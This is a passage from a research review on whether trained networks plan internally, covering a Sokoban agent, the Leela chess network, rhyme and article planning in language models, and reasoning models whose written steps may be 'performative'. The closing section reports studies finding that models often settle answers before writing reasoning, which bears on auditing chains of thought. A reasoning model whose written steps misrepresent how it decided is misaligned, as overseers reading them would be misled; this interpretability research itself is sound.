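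A real devaluation test would be hard to run on this network. Its only input is a picture of the board, with no information about reward, so there is no way to signal that boxes on targets are now worth nothing. The goal is built into the kernels that start routes at the targets. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although nothing could carry them out. Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. That description fits how the network finds and adjusts routes, but it has no means of dropping the goal, so it would presumably go on pushing boxes onto targets even if that outcome lost its value.

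### Other networks and other games

Path channels also appeared when Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically and found between 28 and 36 box and agent channels in each network, with extension kernels like those of the first network. Most of the networks also had the pattern by which competing arrows suppress each other. The ablation figures, though, come only from the first network.

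Bush and colleagues also tested networks with different shapes. A network with one layer and nine ticks per move, and another with nine layers and one tick, both contained readable arrows, and editing the arrows steered the networks. In the nine-layer network, the box arrows were clear only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent arrows in layers 8 and 9. They found much the same in a network with 24 blocks and no memory, where the box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the agent arrows up to about the sixteenth. That network has to build a new plan for every move, and it apparently uses successive blocks to do what the other networks do over time.

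More recent work supports the idea that time and depth can substitute for each other. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents of a related design and finds that a two-layer agent starts with less complete plans than a four-layer one but catches up over the next few moves. *Looped Actor* (2026) builds on the same principle with an agent that applies one block of layers repeatedly, and training determines what the repetition is for. Someone looking for a planner may therefore find only part of a plan in a single snapshot of the network's activity.

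Even for the original network, Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to leave one box and turn to another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan the network picks, for no reason they could find.

Sokoban also suits this kind of planner unusually well. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route, and kernels that process neighbouring squares fit a game in which everything moves one square at a time. Bush and colleagues made a first attempt with a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. Probes could roughly decode which squares the agent would visit over its next 16 steps, and the routes often ended at a power pill or a ghost it could eat. The probes scored lower than in Sokoban, and the researchers did not edit these routes to see whether the agent followed them. They leave open whether an ordinary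 network would learn to plan in a world that isn't a grid.

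## A chess network that finds the right move and then rejects it

The Sokoban network's moves mostly follow from the plan in its channels. The chess network Leela also looks ahead, but it sometimes works out a winning move and then plays a different one. This makes it useful for studying arbitration in a network that has no separate parts for habit and planning.

The network, from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It handles the 64 squares of the board much as a language model handles the words of a text. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and then a feed-forward step transforms the activations at each square separately. After the last layer, a policy head gives every legal move a probability, based on the activations at the move's starting and ending squares. A value head estimates the chances of a win,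 a draw and a loss.

In competition, Leela pairs this network with a tree search. As in MuZero, the policy guides the search and learns from it. Most of the experiments below leave out the search and take the policy's top move after a single pass through the network, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the 15 layers.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6 with check, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not.

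They first used activation patching. For each board, they chose a small change, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's move but little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square at a time. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should matter a lot. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln[p/(1 − p)], by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

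The second test was of how this information reaches the first move. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that links the third move's landing square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

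Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that leaves the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. This effect suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from its new square.

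Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move's landing square from the activations, given where the first move lands. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Leela thus represents a future move and uses it. But planning also involves evaluating possible actions, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if Leela chooses between the lines partly by where they lead.

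Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe decoded the seventh move poorly. L12H12 seems to handle the fifth move in much the same way as the third, which makes a separate memorised rule for each depth less likely. Cruz cautions that these experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

These studies mostly used puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that Leela fails, using the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020.

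In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total of activations. The logit lens feeds the total after some middle layer straight into the output head to show what the network would answer if the later layers added nothing. This is simple in most current language models, but Leela rescales the total after every addition, so the output head can't properly decode a total from a middle layer.

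Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later layers' additions to zero but kept their rescaling. They also removed the rescaling's constant offsets, although keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Their method involves no training. Some other versions of the lens use a small translator for each layer, trained to reproduce the network's final answer, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the output.

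The moves the researchers read from the layers made sense as chess. When they played the layers against each other, the input alone earned a rating of 351, layer 11 a rating of 1,117, layer 13 a rating of 1,670 and the full network a rating of 2,268. However, a move read from layer 8 comes from an ablated network, and the intact network never chose it.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next turn. The table shows how the probabilities of three queen moves change through the network.

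| Reading taken after | Captures on f1 (wins) | Captures on h2 | Retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, too early for the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. The early layers seem to favour queen captures in general, including the losing one on h2. The two captures separate clearly only at layer 12, where L12H12 operates. The last two layers then remove most of the winning move's probability, and the network retreats its queen into a lost position.

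A correct move in a middle layer therefore does not by itself show that the network planned it. A simple rule that favors captures could have produced it by chance.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To check for lucky guesses, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They chose these with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, but also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line after the first move is played for it. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

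The results resembled those for solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching this square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that criterion, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test.

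Cutting the single attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the example, it reduced the queen capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even this small remaining probability depended on look-ahead. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

It is harder to show that look-ahead initially put the correct move on top. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 weight displaced the move in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. A head in layer 13 partly backs up L12H12, and cutting the matching weight there as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, because the information may also travel by other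 paths. But they leave open the possibility that a simpler rule would have found the move anyway in many forgotten puzzles.

### Where the correct move is lost

Much of the change happens in the feed-forward step of layer 14, the last layer. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first after that layer's attention step, and the feed-forward step then demotes it. Earlier layers also contribute. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in only 43.7% of the 8,648 puzzles, and in the queen example most of the drop comes in layer 13.

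Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks, captures or both. In 68.3% of cases, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are biased toward safe play.

To measure such a preference, they borrowed hand-written formulas from an older version of another chess program, Stockfish. Each formula scores one feature of a position, such as the safety of a player's king or the threats the opponent is making. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

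Σ π(m)·[c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 60% and the quiet move 40% has a preference of −12 + 4 = −8. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is −4 + 8 = 4, so it leans towards safety.

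On 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent or expose their king. The later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

### Steering the network away from safety

A lean towards safety in the late layers doesn't prove that it causes the forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to counteract it. For each feature and layer, they calculated how to change the activations so as to increase the full network's preference for that feature, and averaged the result over positions from ordinary games. This gives a direction v of length 1. They then changed the activations h at every square to

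h + α·H·v

where H is the average size of the layer's activations and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting.

That figure is weak evidence on its own, because nearly all the solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures, checks or sacrifices, and any push towards aggressive play should recover some of them. The researchers therefore tested steering on 10,000 general puzzles, including many that Leela already solves. They chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the strength fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed without steering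 and missed 129 it had solved.

Random directions steered the network much less effectively. A more serious concern is that the safety features may work only by pushing the network toward captures and checks. Features that closely track such moves tended to steer better. But three of the four safety features, including the opponent's threats, steered better than this relationship predicted, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, steered only slightly better than predicted.

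But not all of the gains come from undoing an override. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the totals, that works out to about 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved, so in nearly half of the gains there was no correct answer for later layers to override. Steering probably helped there because puzzles reward aggression more often than ordinary games do.

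Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence about the override. Shifting the network toward exposing the opponent's king at that layer raised the share of general puzzles solved to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten ones. In those 240 puzzles, the middle-layer readings barely changed, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds for the correct move appeared only in the final layer. The early steering therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late override.

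### What the training asked for

Leela's policy learns to match the tree search, so the network might reject these moves because the search also rejects them. In that case the network would be doing what it was trained to do, and the fault would lie in the training target.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training would have favored the winning move by running the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data. In the resulting targets, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and ranked first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Layer 13's probabilities were closer to these targets than the final output's were in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Training on these positions would therefore have favored the winning move. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network carried over a preference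 that works well in more typical ones.

The complete chess program usually corrects the mistake, because its search evaluates the position after the sacrifice and finds it winning. The table compares the normal program with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The number of nodes is roughly the number of positions the search may examine.

| Search limit | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
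|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node (no search) | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 nodes | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 128 nodes | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 nodes | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The last layer makes the forgotten puzzles harder for the search, but simply removing it would be a bad repair. When playing without a search, the network would miss almost a quarter of the puzzles it now solves if the layer were removed. The layer also raises the network's playing strength by about 600 rating points. Because it does more than favour safe moves, these figures don't measure how much of the benefit comes from caution.

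### Is playing safe a habit?

Sandmann and colleagues call the late preference for safe moves a prior, meaning a general expectation about which moves tend to be good. This seems a better word than "habit-like", because a habit ties a particular action to particular situations, whereas this preference appears across very different positions and favours no particular move. "Habit-like" is still reasonable, since the preference is learned and fast and can override a move that better serves the network's usual goal.

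Nobody has tested the preference with devaluation either. As with the Sokoban network, Leela's input cannot indicate that the network's usual goal has become worthless.

The mate-in-two puzzles are a little closer to devaluation. Protecting pieces is useful because the game will go on, and a forced checkmate removes that benefit. Leela retreats its queen anyway, rather like a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. However, the network has no information that safety has lost its value except the result of its own look-ahead. If that result reaches the last layer too weakly, the error resembles the faulty goal-directed process that Balleine and Dezfouli warn about.

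The last layers may also do some planning of their own. Researchers have not located the circuit behind the preference. It may react to surface features, such as a queen moving to a square where the opponent can take it, or it may calculate the opponent's replies and overestimate how dangerous they are. The second case would be an error in evaluation rather than a habit competing with a plan.

The value head's estimates are compatible with both explanations. Its average estimated winning chance is 21.6% for forgotten puzzles and 63.0% for solved ones. When the researchers play the correct move and run the network on the resulting position, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. Leela's early layers favour the winning move, but its estimate before the move doesn't reflect the win, so it would be misleading to say that Leela "knows" it is winning and plays safe anyway.

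Some caution about sacrifices is sensible, because a player whose look-ahead misses one reply can give away a queen for nothing. A chess network might do well to discount a long calculation that is often wrong, as in Daw and colleagues' account of arbitration by certainty. Sandmann and colleagues did not test whether the last layers penalise sacrifices more when the look-ahead is less reliable.

### Finding what settles the choice

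An auditor who used the three tests to locate look-ahead in Leela might conclude that the network plays the moves it finds this way. That conclusion would be wrong on the forgotten puzzles, even though the look-ahead is present and affects the output. An auditor who saw only the final moves could wrongly conclude that the network can't find the checkmate. An audit therefore has to locate both the process that plans candidate moves and the process that chooses between them.

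Leela has no arbitration rule to inspect, unlike the controllers whose designers wrote one. Each layer changes the scores of many moves at once, and the network chooses the move with the highest score after the last layer. The last feed-forward step might weigh the look-ahead against a preference for safety that earlier layers computed, or it might produce that preference itself. The steering results are consistent with both explanations, since changing the activations can alter either the preference or the weight it receives.

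The forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one. A useful next experiment would pair each winning sacrifice with a nearly identical position in which the same sacrifice fails, for example because one distant piece has moved. Researchers could measure how much the last layer lowers the sacrifice's score in each position. If it lowers both scores equally, it is applying a fixed preference regardless of what the sacrifice leads to. If it lowers the score much more when the sacrifice fails, the supposed prior is part of the network's planning, and weakening it would make that planning worse.

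## Language models that plan a word before they reach it

Leela represents moves that it has not yet played. A language model might do something similar with words, although it writes only one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and its basic training is to predict the next one. To write a rhyme, it could write whatever follows naturally and look for a rhyming word only at the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it.

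In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended "like a starving rabbit". The word "rabbit" was already present in the model's activity at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line.

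### Tracing a word back to its causes

The team found the word with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input h of a layer's feed-forward step and predicts that step's output:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

As in an autoencoder, z lists how strongly each of many features is present, and most of its values are zero. The W's and b's are weights that the transcoder learns, and f is a simple function applied to each number. Researchers label each feature partly by the words it makes more likely. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to the output of its own layer and later layers.

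An attribution graph then shows how much each feature directly contributed to others on a single prompt. If a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has a strength of 2, and its connection to the "rabbit" feature has a weight of 0.4, it adds 0.8 to "rabbit". These sums only work if the attention heads read from the same positions as in the original run, so the method holds those positions fixed and can't explain why a head read from them. The transcoder also misses part of the model's activity, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

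In the graph for the couplet, the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, and this changed the final word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also made the earlier word "like" more probable by activating features for comparisons.

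The team then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, adding "green" produced a line about shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green". But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the model improvised or the transcoder failed to capture the plan.

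### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word or concept later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write text that prepares for that word or concept, which they call backward planning.

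A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would still write "is" without that representation, so it meets only the first condition. Even together, the two conditions are looser than the definition of planning used for Sokoban and chess, because they don't require the model to evaluate alternatives.

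The main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. In the largest model traced, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "a", the more common article, starts 2 units of log odds ahead of "an", and that the planned noun adds 4 units to whichever article it needs. If the model plans "accountant", "an" ends up 2 units ahead, with a probability of 88%. Deleting the plan lowers that probability to 12%. If the model plans "biologist", "a" has a probability of 99.8%, and deleting the plan lowers it only to 88%. Deleting the plan should therefore reduce the probability of the correct article much more when that article is "an".

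Hanna and Ameisen found this in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, or learned weights. Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse on sentences that needed "an" and barely affected sentences that needed "a". On sentences where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help.

In sentences that needed "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4 and 8 billion parameter models sometimes wrote "an", and the 14 billion parameter model did so over 80% of the time. When the 4 and 8 billion parameter models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded, so the plan was often missing or weak.

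Changing the planning features for "accountant" had a much weaker effect on "an" when the researchers held all other features fixed. Most of the effect therefore passes through intermediate features that select the article, rather than coming directly from how often the two words occur together. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for another task on which it planned, where it had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many dogs were left.

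### Couplets in open models

To choose between "a" and "an", a model only has to anticipate the word that follows. To test planning further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of them, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

Its graphs showed little planning, with few signs at the start of the second line of where the line would end. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed the model's attention back to the last word of the first line, which gave it the sound to match. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word became active slightly earlier. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". This suggests that larger models sometimes plan a short phrase.

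The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word from each new line and found that the rest prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original line did. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model was equally likely to supply the new rhyme after either line. This test could miss a small benefit, because the added features already pushed the model towards the rhyme.

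In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the last word of the first line, using the difference between its average activity for two rhymes, and this changed the rhyme in every model. This result alone is only weak evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also has to look up the word it should rhyme with.

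Their evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme is more informative. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the line. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. In one couplet about a bird's wing, steering Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, towards words like "light" made it write "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". The word "golden" makes "light" easy to guess even without the first line.

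The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A line passes the second test if its last few words lead towards the rhyme, so a model could pass by planning only a short phrase. The steering may carry meaning as well as sound. Many words that rhyme with "light" concern brightness or darkness, and a line on that subject would tend to end in one of them anyway. Short-range planning therefore looks fairly common in these models, but there is little evidence that they often compose a whole line around its last word.

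### Information at the line break that most models don't use

In Claude, the plan was at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for a plan at the same position in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, first with probes and then with activation patching (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026).

On ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word was also about eight tokens past the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. They also did better than probes on the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma 3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the larger models had a clear advantage.

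The models may not use this information, though. The line break comes right after the word that sets the rhyme, so the model's activity there may contain traces of that word that later computation doesn't use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that information about future text may reflect anticipation, or may be present because it helps with the current word.

To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui paired first lines that end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activity from the "fear" line into a run on the "fright" line and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of copying activity from all layers at once, at either the last word or the line break.

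| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break. The information that can be read there increases gradually with model size, but its effect on the rhyme appears abruptly in that model and is absent from a much larger one. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of lines, though the contrast between the models is too large to be explained by this.

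Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed that only the last word mattered in the early layers. Around layer 30, the last word's influence dropped sharply and the line break's rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying from the last word to the line break. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried between the two positions, the model switched rhymes in 57% of samples. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

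A model that moves a rhyme to the line break might just be storing it there until the end of the line, which wouldn't be planning. But Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break in this model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, almost as effectively as steering at the last word. The same was true of Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. These two models are the closest open counterparts to Claude. Size alone doesn't determine where a model keeps its rhyme, since the smaller of the two has far fewer parameters than several models that don't use the line break.

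### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin (2026) argued in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that planning and factual recall work differently inside a model. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads pass it on, and no later layer corrects it.

In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, six methods that did not use transcoder features to pick out rhyming words, including steering and activation patching, never produced the intended rhyme. One of these methods did work on a fact: adding the difference between the model's activity for France and for Germany changed its answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. When the same method was used on rhymes, its probability of success stayed below 0.5% for each of 20 groups. Steering with transcoder features did work on rhymes, raising the probability of the word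 "around" from almost zero to 46%.

Most of the failed attempts intervened just before the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes without a transcoder by intervening at the end of the first line, so the failures do not show that planning can be detected only with a transcoder. A revised version of the paper reporting those failures limits its claim to the six methods tested.

The evidence for early commitment is also mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the activity at the subject of a factual sentence changed the answer in 22.5% of cases when done in the first four layers and in none when done in the last four. But by the last four layers the model may have copied the subject to another position, as Gemma 3 27B does with its rhymes. Changing the original would then have no effect even if later layers could still revise the answer. In a more direct test, adding a contradictory rhyme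 feature in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B did not change the model's choice. Leela's last layers do overturn earlier choices, so transformers can revise a choice that late.

Jacopin also compared the attention heads involved in rhyming and factual recall. Five heads in Llama responded in more than one rhyming prompt, and none of them was among the ten most important for facts. This is weak evidence that the two tasks use separate routes, because there were only four rhyming prompts and one of them relied mainly on the same head as factual recall.

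### A stress test of the original finding

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later tested the Claude result on seven combinations of four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six open transcoders. As in Claude, steering worked at only one position, but that position was at or next to the last token before the rhyming word, not at the line break.

The effect of random features on the words they promote was also greatest there. So the position mostly shows where the next word is easiest to change, and gives little evidence of where a model commits to a rhyme. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

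Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore had the models write the whole last line while steering them at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. With "around" added, a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the original poem. Across 8,640 lines from all the tested models and conditions, steering at the line break never reliably redirected the rhyme.

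The last experiment, which used no transcoder, took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word that sets the rhyme, and copied the line-break activity from one poem into the other at every layer. Gemma 2 2B switched rhymes in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The activity at the line break differed between the poems, so this small model has some information there that it doesn't use for the rhyme.

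Forward planning is the most widely replicated part of the original finding. In many models, changing stored rhyme information changes a later word. The special role of the line break replicates in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but in none of the other models tested causally. In open models, nobody has found the most striking part of the original result, a specific word like "rabbit" that is active at the line break and shapes the whole line. These results don't refute the finding for Claude, which is probably far larger than the models in the stress test. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote instead of tracing them back from a finished line, so the steering experiments could have missed a plan stored in another form.

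### Planning and improvising in the same model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Claude's, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Until then, the model had features for the sound of "it" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model seems to have improvised, combining these two associations to produce "habit" when the line needed an ending.

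The same model does plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The correct code names the list, adds a comma, and then gives a sorting rule that contains "1". Features for "1" were active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule.

They applied this test to 60 problems that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, while 36 fitted neither label clearly. The model sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which it would use. An earlier version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it planned towards two different formulas, and gave the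 right answer when the researchers suppressed the wrong formula. The extra training seems to have improved the model's choice of plan more than it created the ability to plan.

The labelling rule is fairly generous, because a feature counts as representing a future word if that word is among the few words it promotes most, even when the others are unrelated. A feature labelled "1" might instead indicate that another argument is coming, which would also explain the comma.

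So far, no one has found a component dedicated to either planning or improvisation. The features for a planned word appear to be the ordinary features for that word. Claude's "green" feature, for example, responds to the word in many contexts. When the model plans, the feature becomes active early and affects the words leading up to "green", while in improvisation the same kind of feature matters only when the model is about to write the word.

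Attention heads are somewhat more specialised. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and a different head that mattered most when the model answered questions. But the first two heads carry the rhyme from the first line to the second, which a model also needs when it improvises, so removing them would probably harm both planning and improvising. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for different tasks rather than a general planning circuit.

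The "accountant" features are the closest thing to a removable plan. Deleting them makes the model write its default "a" instead of "an", and that default is at most habit-like. This is half of a dissociation, and it removes one plan but not the ability to plan.

None of these studies devalued an outcome. Suppressing "rabbit" deletes the goal instead of making it worthless. In a closer test, researchers would tell the model that "accountant" is no longer an acceptable answer and then ask it to complete the sentence. A model that plans the noun should switch to "a bookkeeper". One that has only learned to write "an" after "financial records is" should still write "an", even if it then avoids the forbidden word. If the model did write "an", researchers would have to check that it hadn't planned "auditor" instead.

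## Whether a reasoning model's written steps decide its answer

The models in the previous section had to do any planning inside their activations. A reasoning model can also work through a problem in a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate steps that it writes before answering and that may run to thousands of words. Everything it writes becomes input for the words that follow, so the text can serve as working memory.

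An auditor can learn why a reasoning model gave an answer by reading its written steps if the model reaches the answer by writing them. But the model may instead settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, in which case the auditor has to look for the decision in the activations. A model could also start with an answer and still change it while writing.

### Three ways to read an answer early

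In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps.

The team took the text up to many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, in three ways. The first was an attention probe, which used the activations at all the tokens so far and had learned which tokens to weight most. Ordinary probes, which use one token at a time, did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, in which the researchers cut the text off and made the model choose an option immediately. In the third, a separate language model read only the text and named the option the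 first model had settled on, or replied that the text did not show one yet.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the reader of the text matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. They call this genuine reasoning.

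One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

To put a number on this, the team compared how fast the accuracy of two methods rises over the chain of thought:

performativity = |Δprobe − Δreader|

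The team calculated each Δ as an average slope, in steps of 5% of the text. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% and the reader's from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the performativity is 0.40. If both accuracies rise from 30% to 90%, the performativity is zero.

| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
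| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

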